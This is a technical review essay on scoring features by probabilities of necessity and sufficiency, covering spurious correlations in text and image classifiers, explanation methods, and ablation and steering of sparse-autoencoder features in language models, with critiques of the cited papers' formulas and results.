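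On CIFAR-100, a set of small images whose 100 classes were taught in ten batches, adding the terms based on PNS to DER, a standard method that adds branches, raised final accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 60.5%. The terms also improved three other methods that add branches in every comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These results, averaged over five runs, are the most consistent evidence that such terms can raise accuracy.

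The method could improve accuracy even without finding features that cause the label. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the loss is low, the correct class must lead by a minimum margin on the original features and trail by a minimum margin on the shifted ones. A low loss also keeps the features of different current classes a minimum distance apart. Wider margins between similar classes could improve accuracy whether the features that separate them cause the label, such as a bird's beak, or only correlate with it, such as the background.

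## How are words and phrases scored?

Text suits the counterfactual test better than images. If we replace one word in a review, we know exactly what changed, and the result is usually another readable review that an annotator can label. Removing a dog's face from a photograph, by contrast, means redrawing hundreds of pixels.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people edit whole documents to fit a different label, producing texts much like the edited reviews in the CAUSAL-REP experiments. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did almost as well on each set as those trained on that set alone. But an editor may change several words at once, so these edits do not give a score for any single word.

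### Replacing one word

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) applied Wang and Jordan's definitions of PN and PS to a single word, with the rest of the text held fixed. Averaging over texts gives the word's overall scores. Most of their examples come from natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For instance, "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so "not" is necessary for the label here.

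The same word can have different scores in different contexts. If the first sentence is "The woman was happy" and the second says she angrily remarked that something will not work, the contradiction comes from "angrily", so the PN of "not" is low. A film's title usually doesn't affect whether a review is positive, but "Titanic" does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues hid the word, had a language model fill the gap with a different word, and labeled the new text themselves. From 20 randomly chosen examples, they estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap (when the second sentence reuses the words of the first) and 0 for punctuation. These estimates are rough, because even if there were 20 examples for each feature, a result of 0 would be compatible with a true PN of up to about 0.14. Joshi and colleagues give no estimates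 of PS.

How the gap is filled also affects the score. A language model picks words that suit the rest of the sentence, so in "This movie is excellent and marvelous" it would probably replace "excellent" with other praise. The label would then stay positive and PN would be low. Drawing a word at random from the whole vocabulary would give a different PN, but the resulting sentence would often make no sense.

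### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if its probability of sufficiency (PS) is low, and divide spurious features into two kinds. Irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, also have a low probability of necessity (PN). Necessary features, such as "not", have a high PN but cannot produce the label alone.

Word overlap is also necessary but insufficient for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher", or "paid" with "liked", in the second sentence removes the entailment. But "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from the first sentence, even though it uses the same words.

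To find out whether the two kinds need different treatment, they trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. They added "!!" to a quarter of the pairs as an irrelevant feature, and 90% of the pairs with "!!" were neutral. To remove a feature from the trained model, they first balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label. They then repeatedly found a direction in the representation from which a linear classifier could detect the feature and deleted that direction.

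Removing "!!" had little effect on the model's accuracy. Removing word overlap took about 300 rounds, and accuracy then fell sharply on pairs with high overlap but no entailment, and less on average. As negation was removed, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly. Some of these losses may come from removing other information as well, because the representation has 1,024 dimensions and 300 rounds would delete nearly 30% of them if each round removed one.

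They also measured how easily a linear classifier could detect each feature after different kinds of training. Higher numbers mean easier detection.

| Training method | "!!" | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Group DRO | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

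The last two methods give more weight to examples that the spurious feature does not help to classify. Group DRO and balancing the data made "!!" much harder to detect, but no method made overlap or negation harder to detect. A model that has to distinguish "good" from "not good" must represent "not" in some form, so finding negation in a representation does not show that training failed.

Unequal accuracy does not show this either. A model trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. A model needs to know synonyms to see that staying cold "for the whole week" entails staying cold "for the entire week", and geography to see that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. With "!!", the model did about equally well on both groups.

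Tests for necessary features are also hard to design, because a test writer who keeps word overlap high must change something else to change the label. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time in MultiNLI but only 56.2% in HANS, a test built to expose reliance on overlap. Part of this gap may come from unfamiliar grammar, since HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors".

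### Is "not" a spurious feature?

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so a word is completely non-spurious only if adding it would produce the label in every text. They concede that this may be too strict, because context can change the effect of any word. For example, "excellent" doesn't make a review positive in the phrase "far from excellent". In practice, they suggest treating a word as non-spurious if its PS is high.

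The MultiNLI training data in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) contain 67,376 entailed pairs and 66,630 neutral pairs without negation. We can use these counts to roughly estimate the PS of "not". If adding "not" turned every entailed pair into a contradiction and left every neutral pair neutral, its PS for "contradiction" would be 0.50. Its spuriousness would also be 0.50, even though annotators need to read "not" to label many pairs correctly.

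Kaushik and colleagues use "spurious" differently, for associations that come from confounding rather than from a causal effect. A single correlation can come from both. In the MultiNLI data, 76% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of other pairs. Part of this difference comes from the meaning of "not", and part from the writers' habit of negating the first sentence to produce a contradiction. Only the part due to habit is spurious under this definition.

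Wang and Jordan assess whether the representation as a whole is sufficient, and they use conditional PNS to test each dimension with the others held fixed. For example, suppose there are four equally common reviews, where "good" and "not bad" are positive, and "bad" and "not good" are negative. A representation that records the adjective and whether "not" is present determines the label. With the adjective fixed, adding or removing "not" always changes the label, so "not" has a conditional PNS of 1 and belongs in the representation.

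CAUSAL-REP could still miss "not". The word makes "good" negative and "bad" positive, and these effects cancel out, like those of the feature that helped in parks and hurt on streets. A linear model that adds separate effects for "not" and the word it modifies would therefore give "not" a coefficient of 0. To capture the effect of "not", the model would have to include an interaction between the two words, or one dimension of the representation would have to encode their combination.

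One of the experiments by Joshi and colleagues has the same structure. The label is 1 if the first two symbols in a sequence match, and the presence of the symbol 2 reverses it. They present this symbol as a spurious feature with a high PN. But adding it to any sequence with label 0 changes the label to 1, so its PS is 1 and its spuriousness is 0 by their definition. The experiment leaves out the neutral pairs that make "not" insufficient in natural language inference.

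*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two properties that people often conflate when they call a correlation "spurious". A word is informative if texts that contain it have a different distribution of labels from texts that don't. The label is invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label. The paper responds to a proposal by Matt Gardner and colleagues that, in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

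Eisenstein's argument uses a simple grammar for reviews such as "The pizza was amazing". Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. "Pizza" is then informative, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the label. In the four reviews about "good" and "bad", neither "not" nor the adjective is informative alone, yet changing either one changes the label.

In less balanced data, "not" and "great" can look alike on both measures. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, 10% of positive reviews use a phrase like "not terrible", 30% of negative ones use a phrase like "not great", and the rest use an adjective without negation, then 75% of reviews with a negation are negative and 75% of those with a positive adjective are positive. Changing either word would also change the label. Eisenstein concludes that neither measure gives a reason to single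 out negation as spurious, and that people need to apply their knowledge of the task. Words like "pizza" are the ones to worry about, because they are informative even though changing them would not change the label.

Joshi and colleagues call these words irrelevant, so the two papers largely agree on what a model should ignore. The disagreement over "not" is mainly about terminology, but it matters in practice because a method that removes every feature with a low PS would remove "not" as well as "pizza".

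### Several words with the same effect

Redundancy is another problem for scoring single words. Removing "excellent" from a sentence makes little difference if the sentence also contains "marvelous", as with any two features that are each enough for the label. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, measured how much positive words raise the chance that a sentence from a Kindle review is positive. The average effect was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but only 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative. For negative words, the effect shrank from −0.493 to −0.207.

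A method that keeps only words with large effects may therefore discard "excellent". Cheng and colleagues propose using PN and PS instead. If a word never makes a sentence less positive, PN is the effect divided by the share of sentences that are positive with the word, and PS is the effect divided by the share that are negative without it. All these quantities hold the rest of the sentence fixed. Only PS can solve the problem, because its divisor shrinks along with the effect, while PN's divisor grows towards 1. The figures below are invented, but their effects are close to the measured ones.

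| Rest of the sentence | Positive with the word | Positive without it | Effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 95% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Three extra positive words | 98% | 74% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

Cheng and colleagues rank words by a weighted sum of PN and PS. With equal weights, this sum falls by 22% in the example, while the effect falls by 56%, so the sum is only a partial remedy. PS is also sensitive to errors in the effect when nearly every sentence is positive. If only 2% of sentences without the word are negative, an error of one percentage point in the effect changes PS by 0.5.

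Their method treats the highest-ranked words as causal and the rest as spurious. It then trains the classifier so that removing spurious words changes a sentence's representation little and removing causal words changes it a lot. The printed training loss swaps the terms for these two goals, presumably by mistake.

They trained classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested them on another, using three collections and three language models. The method was the most accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons. On average, it beat ordinary training by 2.0 percentage points and the best competing method, which uses causal effects, by 0.9. These results do not show how much of the benefit came from PN and PS and how much from the added training loss.

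An earlier version of the work, *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests the ranking more directly by comparing the words each method would remove with words that people had marked as causal or spurious. The table gives the share of removed words that were spurious. The last column gives the share expected from removing marked words at random, calculated from the number of words of each kind.

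| Dataset | Effects | PN and PS | Effects, trained on marked words | PN and PS, trained on marked words | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 34.8% | 39.3% | 31.5% | 46.1% | 34% |
| Kindle | 44.5% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 54% |
| Toxic comments | 42.1% | 28.9% | 55.3% | 63.2% | 39% |
| Toxic tweets | 62.5% | 61.1% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 62% |

Without human help, PN and PS did slightly better than effects on the two review datasets and worse on the two toxicity datasets. They beat random choice only on IMDB, assuming the methods were choosing among marked words. When a second classifier learned from the marked words, PN and PS did better than effects on all four datasets, but someone has to mark the words first. The later paper reports that PN and PS identified causal words better on all its datasets, using word labels that an OpenAI model generated and people checked.

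Negation remains a problem for both versions. Their formulas assume that a word always pushes the label in the same direction, but "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. Suppose a review with "bad" has a 95% chance of being negative without "not" and a 30% chance with it. If the method has classed "not" as a negative word, the formula gives a PN of −2.2, which is impossible for a probability. Such values would push "not" down the ranking, and the earlier version replaces the lowest-ranked words with blanks. Both papers acknowledge that negation breaks the assumption.

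### Selecting the words that justify a label

Some classifiers select a few words from a text and predict the label from those words alone. The selected words, called a rationale, are meant to show people why the classifier chose the label. But a classifier trained for accuracy can select the wrong words. People who dislike a beer's aroma often also dislike how it feels in the mouth (its palate), so a classifier rating aroma may select comments about the palate.

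*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses conditional PNS to choose rationales. In its causal model, an annotator reads a text, marks the important words and then chooses a label based on the marked words. Zⱼ records whether word j is marked, so the intervention hides or reveals a word without changing the text. The lower bound on the word's score is again a difference between two probabilities of the label, one with word j selected and one with it hidden. The other selections stay the same, and negative differences count as 0. The bound requires consistency and assumes that the text contains everything that affects both the selection and the label. It is exact under monotonicity.

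In practice, Zhang and colleagues get both probabilities by giving the model's predictor the rationale with and without the word. The score therefore measures how much the predictor relies on the word. If the predictor has learned to associate commas with good beers, a comma can score highly.

The training objective combines accuracy, a penalty for selecting many words, and a reward equal to the average of log(score + c). To save time, each step scores only a random sample of the selected words. The value of c affects the optimisation, although Zhang and colleagues, who set it to 1, state that it does not. With c = 1, two words scoring 0 and 0.8 give a reward of 0.29, close to the 0.34 for two words scoring 0.4 each. With c = 0.001, the rewards would be −3.6 and −0.9. A useless or redundant word therefore reduces the reward only slightly when c is 1, whereas the geometric mean in their definition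 falls to 0 if any word scores 0.

The method was tested on beer reviews in which people had marked the relevant words. In one experiment, a comma or a full stop was added to the start of each training review so that the punctuation matched the label 80% of the time. The test reviews had no added punctuation. In the table, F1 measures agreement with the human markings on a scale from 0 to 100, and FR is a competing method.

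| Method | Added marks selected (aroma / palate) | F1 (aroma / palate) | Accuracy (aroma / palate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the PNS term | 97.6% / 23.2% | 20.1 / 21.6 | 80.2% / 75.2% |
| With the PNS term | 37.9% / 3.0% | 37.8 / 23.8 | 85.0% / 73.0% |
| FR, original settings | 41.2% / 11.6% | 27.0 / 21.7 | 84.5% / 76.2% |
| FR, half the training | not reported | 39.0 / 32.6 | 78.0% / 76.3% |

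The difference between the first two rows is good evidence that the added term helps, because the methods are otherwise the same. The term also helped on ordinary beer reviews, where F1 rose from 30.1 to 39.0 for aroma and by 1 to 3 points for appearance and palate. But the comparison with FR depends on the settings. After half the training, FR agreed better with people on both aspects and was more accurate on palate, though less accurate on aroma. Zhang and colleagues report these results in an appendix and did not retune the other methods in the same way.

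The estimated score is a poor guide to which method avoids spurious words. FR had the lowest score on ordinary beer reviews among the methods compared, but it selected far fewer of the added marks than the version without the PNS term. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FR selects words conservatively and so misses some necessary ones.

On hotel reviews, the method reached an F1 of 36.9, compared with 35.3 without the PNS term, but FR predicted the label more accurately (97.3% against 94.0%). Another test used the medical claims of 40,000 patients to identify those with geographic atrophy, an eye disease. The method ranked a patient with the disease above one without it 84.3% of the time, compared with 84.2% for FR. For one patient, it selected known risk factors (diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and vision defects), but no experts had marked the relevant records across the dataset.

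### Reweighting the last layer

Zhou and Zhu apply conditional PNS to the features inside a text classifier instead of to words. Their two-stage method builds on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models trained in the ordinary way often learn useful features but weight them badly.

1. Train BERT, an earlier language model, with a penalty that makes the 128 or 150 features in its last layer less correlated.
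2. Freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer. The training loss rewards features with a high PNS and gives more weight to groups of examples that the model from stage 1 tended to misclassify.

The program scores a feature by setting it to 0, leaving the others unchanged, and comparing the outputs before and after. The correct lower bound is the probability of the right label with the feature minus that probability without it. Zhou and Zhu instead subtract the probability of a wrong label without the feature, both in their theorem and in their description of how to estimate the bound.

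If their program also contains this error, training would favour features that make no difference. Suppose the probability of the right label is 0.9 with or without a feature. The correct bound is 0, but the printed formula gives 0.8, even though PNS cannot exceed 0.1 in this case. For a feature whose removal lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the correct bound is 0.7 and the printed formula gives 0.1.

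The full method nevertheless improved worst-group accuracy. Like the full method, AFR (in the table) retrains the last layer with more weight on difficult examples, but it has no PNS term.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | AFR | Zhou and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Mentions of gender, race and similar traits | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.9% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
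| Yelp | Writing style | 85.0% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| Beer reviews | Comments on another aspect | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

Overall accuracy was 90.0% on CivilComments and 80.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 92.6% and 82.4% under ordinary training. Group DRO, which needs group labels, reached 77.7% accuracy in the worst group on MultiNLI.

The PNS term contributed little on its own in a test on the Yelp reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. It raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.8%, while reducing correlations between features raised it to 86.6%. Adding the PNS term to the other two components raised accuracy from 87.0% to 88.7%. The reported percentages fit a worst group of 231 reviews, so the last gain would be four reviews. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

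## Can the same test show which features a model itself uses?

Turning a feature on or off can change the label that annotators would give, the output of a model, or both. Suppose a network has learned to output "dog" whenever it detects grass. Removing the lawn from a photograph of a dog changes the network's output but not the label. Erasing the dog and leaving the lawn changes the label but not the output. Grass is therefore a cause of the output but not of the label. Testing features against both the output and the label can reveal spurious features that a model relies on and genuine features that it does not use.

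### Why outputs are easier to test than labels

Most of the difficulty with labels comes from having only one per example. But a developer can run a network again on an altered photograph to get its output with and without the feature. If the network involves no randomness, any difference between the two outputs comes from the alteration. The developer can then find PNS by counting, without needing bounds, monotonicity or an estimate of the common cause C.

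Altering the image is harder, because covering a dog's face with a black rectangle removes the face but also adds a rectangle, which may be unlike anything in the network's training data. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing face or the added rectangle. The network also returns an output for any set of pixel values, including meaningless images that annotators could decline to label.

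Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, proposed necessity and sufficiency as a common framework for methods that explain a model's outputs. Their method, LENS, searches for the smallest sets of features that meet a required level of either one. In the same year, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi introduced LEWIS, which gives counterfactual scores to single attributes for one case, a group of cases or the whole model. Necessity and sufficiency often select different features. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common explanation methods do not reliably find either necessary or sufficient features.

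### Explaining a model by regions

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, explain a model by a pair of regions. The input region A might cover certain combinations of income and debt, and the output region B might cover risk scores above 0.8. The aim is for the output f(X) to fall in B when, and only when, the input X lies in A. The score is:

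PNS(A, B) = P(f(X) in B | X in A) · P(f(X) not in B | X not in A)

The formula multiplies the two shares because the two inputs, one from inside A and one from outside, are drawn independently. The results list the shares as PS and PN, but they differ from Pearl's quantities, which start from a case whose actual output we know.

Pairing unrelated inputs also gives irrelevant features scores above zero. If half of all outputs fall in B whether or not the input is in A, the score is ½ · ½ = 0.25, even though A makes no difference. A feature that is only correlated with the real cause can score much higher. Suppose a network responds only to dog faces, half of the photographs show a face, and grass appears in 90% of photographs with a face and 10% of those without. The region "photographs with grass" then scores 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81.

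The training procedure largely corrects this. It builds each test input from two examples, taking the features under test from the first and the rest from the second, and uses the same second example on both sides of the comparison. The face then stays the same whether or not there is grass, so grass scores 0. But mixing two examples can produce impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years in the same job.

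Chen and colleagues compared their method with 17 others on four datasets. It had the highest PNS on all four:

| Method | Mushrooms | Loan arrears | Phishing websites | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Best other method | 0.966 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| LENS | 0.250 | 0.454 | 0.467 | 0.507 |
| LEWIS | 0.503 | 0.347 | 0.675 | 0.458 |

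The comparison puts LENS and LEWIS at a disadvantage. They return features rather than regions, so Chen and colleagues turned those features into a box around the average input with the target output. Chen and colleagues also scored the other methods on a fixed output region but let their own method learn one. On the mushroom data, the reported PS and PN imply that the output fell in B for 51.9% of inputs inside the LENS box and 51.8% of those outside it. Knowing whether an input was in the box therefore barely helped predict its output, but this may be because of how the box was built rather than which features LENS chose.

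### How the definitions drift

*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi et al., 2026) applies the scores to models that classify time series, such as electrocardiograms. A heart attack can raise one part of the signal, the ST segment, in some leads and lower it in opposite leads. Either pattern alone may be enough for a model to output "heart attack". But if the model relies mainly on the raised segments, hiding them changes its output, while hiding the lowered ones does not. A method that looks only for sufficient patterns cannot show which of the two the model relies on.

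Ma and colleagues define their scores with two interventions. "Keep" preserves the selected parts of the signal and replaces everything else with random values typical of the training data. "Remove" replaces the selected parts and preserves the rest.

PS = P(output stays the same under "keep" | output changes under "remove")

PN = P(output changes under "remove" | output stays the same under "keep")

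Pearl's PN conditions on what actually happened: the pattern was present and the model gave its output. Ma and colleagues condition on the result of another intervention. The difference can be large, as in these invented results for 100 signals:

| | "Remove" changes the output | "Remove" leaves the output the same |
|---|---|---|
| **"Keep" leaves the output the same** | 18 | 2 |
| **"Keep" changes the output** | 32 | 48 |

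Removing the pattern changes the output for 50 of the 100 signals, so PN in Pearl's sense is 0.5. Under the new definition only the first row counts, and PN is 18/20, or 0.9.

PS here differs even more from Pearl's definition. Measuring Pearl's PS would mean adding the pattern to signals that lack it and that the model does not classify as a heart attack, whereas "keep" starts from signals that already have both the pattern and that classification.

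In practice, the method does not compute these ratios. It first learns which parts of a signal are enough to preserve the output. To judge necessity, it represents the signal with hidden factors, changes one of them, works out how the change would carry forward in time with the noise held fixed, and rebuilds the signal. The necessity score is the resulting drop in the probability the model gives to its original output. Holding the noise fixed follows Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, and rebuilding the signal is meant to avoid unnatural inputs. However, the quality of the result depends on the learned factors, and one of the paper's necessity tests still replaces values with random noise.

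On three simulated datasets where the decisive parts were known, the method ranked those parts more accurately than six others did. On a scale from 0 to 1, it led the next best method by 0.06 on one dataset and by 0.02 to 0.03 on the other two. In an example from an epilepsy dataset, three methods each selected half of a signal, and each selection was enough to preserve the model's output, but the selections differed in how necessary they were. Removing the half selected by an older method, TimeX, lowered the model's confidence by 0.001. The drop was 0.514 for its successor, TimeX++, and 0.740 for the new method.

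### Does PNS blame the wrong cause?

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) objects that PNS can rank causes wrongly for an individual. It describes a bank that checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5% of the time. A woman who passes gets one 90% of the time, and a woman who fails never does. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected without a check. Intuitively, she is rejected because of her gender, not her credit.

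PNS gives the opposite ranking:

- **Gender, 0.045.** If Alice had been a man, the bank would have run a check with probability 0.9 and overlooked the bad credit with probability 0.05.
- **Credit, 0.18.** If her credit had been good, the bank would have run a check with probability 0.2 and then approved the loan with probability 0.9.

The second calculation leaves out the fact that the bank did not check Alice's credit. Credit does not affect whether the bank runs a check, so better credit would not have helped her. Once we condition on the missing check, the PNS of credit falls to 0. The PNS of gender lies between 0.044 and 0.05, depending on how we link the chance events that decide whether the bank checks a woman and whether it checks a man, so gender now ranks first. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that conditioning on further facts does not help, but they add only Alice's gender and credit,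 not the missing check. Their figure of 0.18 is correct for somebody who knows only that the bank rejected a woman with bad credit, since the bank might have checked her.

A stricter version of the example does show a limit of PNS. Suppose the bank checks every man and no women, and rejects everyone who fails. Alice would have failed the check if she had been a man, and as a woman she would still have been rejected with better credit. So gender and credit both have a PNS of 0, even if we use every known fact. This is close to the case of the two children whose stones hit a window together, and the proposed solution is similar. We hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a check. A man who had not failed one would have received the loan, so gender counts as a cause and credit does not.

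Urbaniak and colleagues turn this into a graded score by averaging over many choices of which facts to hold fixed. Their method requires a full causal model, and the user must decide how much weight to give each choice.

### Features inside language models

The features so far belong to the input. Researchers can also alter what a network computes along the way, because they can record and change every intermediate value. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands:

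activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each feature has a fixed direction, dⱼ, and a strength, zⱼ, which is 0 for most features on any given text. Ablation tests whether an active feature is necessary for the output by setting its strength to 0. Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient for the output by adding a multiple of its direction.

Researchers usually find a feature for a topic or behaviour by looking for one whose activity correlates with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examined whether such features have the expected effects in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely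 changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish".

Guo and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting the effect of an ablation. One extrapolates from the correlation between a feature's strength and the probability of the answer. The other uses the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. Among ablations that had an effect, the gradient method predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the correlation method. The correlation method scored below 50% partly because it used only the last position in the text, where many of these features are never active. It predicted no effect for those features, which counted as wrong.

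As with two pixels that always have equal values, observed activations cannot show how the output would respond to a change that never occurs among them. In this study, steering moved the activations almost entirely in directions that the observed prompts did not cover, although each group had at most eleven prompts and a larger sample would have covered more. This gap is hard to fill for labels, but a network's response can be estimated from the gradient for small changes and measured by rerunning the network for large ones. The gradient alone is not enough for strong steering. At five times a feature's highest observed strength, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

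A feature can also point in the right direction but never become active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small artificial model that represented 22 known features, then matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 matches passed the usual similarity threshold, but in two of them the SAE feature was never active when the known feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, this happened in three of the 18 matches that passed. The abstract's figure of up to 77% comes from an earlier run and includes matches below the threshold.

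Ablating these features did nothing because they were already off, but steering worked in all five cases. The model had stored pairs of known features as opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each pair, which became active for only one end. Steering this feature in the opposite direction produced the known feature at the other end, with an effect 143 to 310 times the average effect on the other known features. PN is undefined here, not 0, because it concerns cases in which the feature is on, and there are none.

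Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Even with a lower threshold, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was never active. Ablating a matching feature changed the model's scores for words related to its concept by a median of 1.6 times as much as for words related to other concepts. With so few features, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 5.3, so the experiment does not establish that the effects were specific to the concept.

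### Small effects and redundant features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features tied to a single word, which makes their meaning easy to check. They ablated such features in every layer for seven pairs of a language model and an SAE, 208 layers in all. As a control, they ablated random features of similar strength. In 178 of the layers, ablating the single-word features lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating the random ones.

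Many of these effects are small. Features for ordinary nouns, about half of the total, lowered the word's score by an average of 0.063. If the other words' scores stayed the same, this would reduce a probability of 50% to about 48%, which would seldom change the word the model chooses. Features for numbers lowered the score by an average of 0.522, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

The features also differed in how easily others could replace them. Cho and colleagues compared a ranking of words read from the same layer before and after each ablation. Ablating a feature left its word at or near its previous rank for 96–98% of features in LlamaScope, one family of SAEs, and for 62–71% in the GemmaScope family on Gemma 2. Other features apparently made up for the loss, much as "marvelous" keeps a review positive after someone deletes "excellent". Cho and colleagues suspect the difference comes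 from how the SAEs were trained, but the two families were also trained on different language models.

### Average effects and single outputs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relate such experiments to Pearl's three levels. Ablations usually support second-level claims, which are about average effects over a set of prompts. The claim that a feature was necessary for the output on a particular prompt is a third-level claim. Their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals found that about half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

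Two features can have the same average effect on the probability of a model's answer but different values of PN. Suppose ablating a feature lowers that probability by 5 percentage points on average. The probability might fall from 100% to 0% on one prompt in twenty and stay the same on the others, in which case PN is 0.05. Or it might fall from 95% to 90% on every prompt. In this second case, if the model always gives its most probable answer, no answer changes and PN is 0.

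Joshi and colleagues add that a claim about a single prompt requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. For a network without random steps, the network itself can serve as this model. Running the same prompt again with one feature set to 0 leaves all the earlier computations unchanged and lets the later ones respond, which gives the counterfactual output directly. Two counts would then yield scores in Pearl's sense:

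- **PN:** among prompts on which the feature is active and the model gives a certain answer, the share that lose the answer after ablation.
- **PS:** among prompts with neither the feature nor the answer, the share that gain the answer after steering.

Guo, Bal and Cho and their colleagues intervened on the right variables, but they mainly measured changes in scores or probabilities. The averages they published cannot be converted into PN or PS.

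Both counts would still depend on what "off" and "on" mean. Setting a feature to 0, setting it to its average and copying its strength from another prompt are different interventions, and strong steering can push activations far outside their usual range. One remedy is to draw the new strength from the values the feature has in ordinary texts, as a functional intervention draws new images from a collection. The scores would then depend on the choice of texts, as the scores of "dog face" depend on the choice of photographs.
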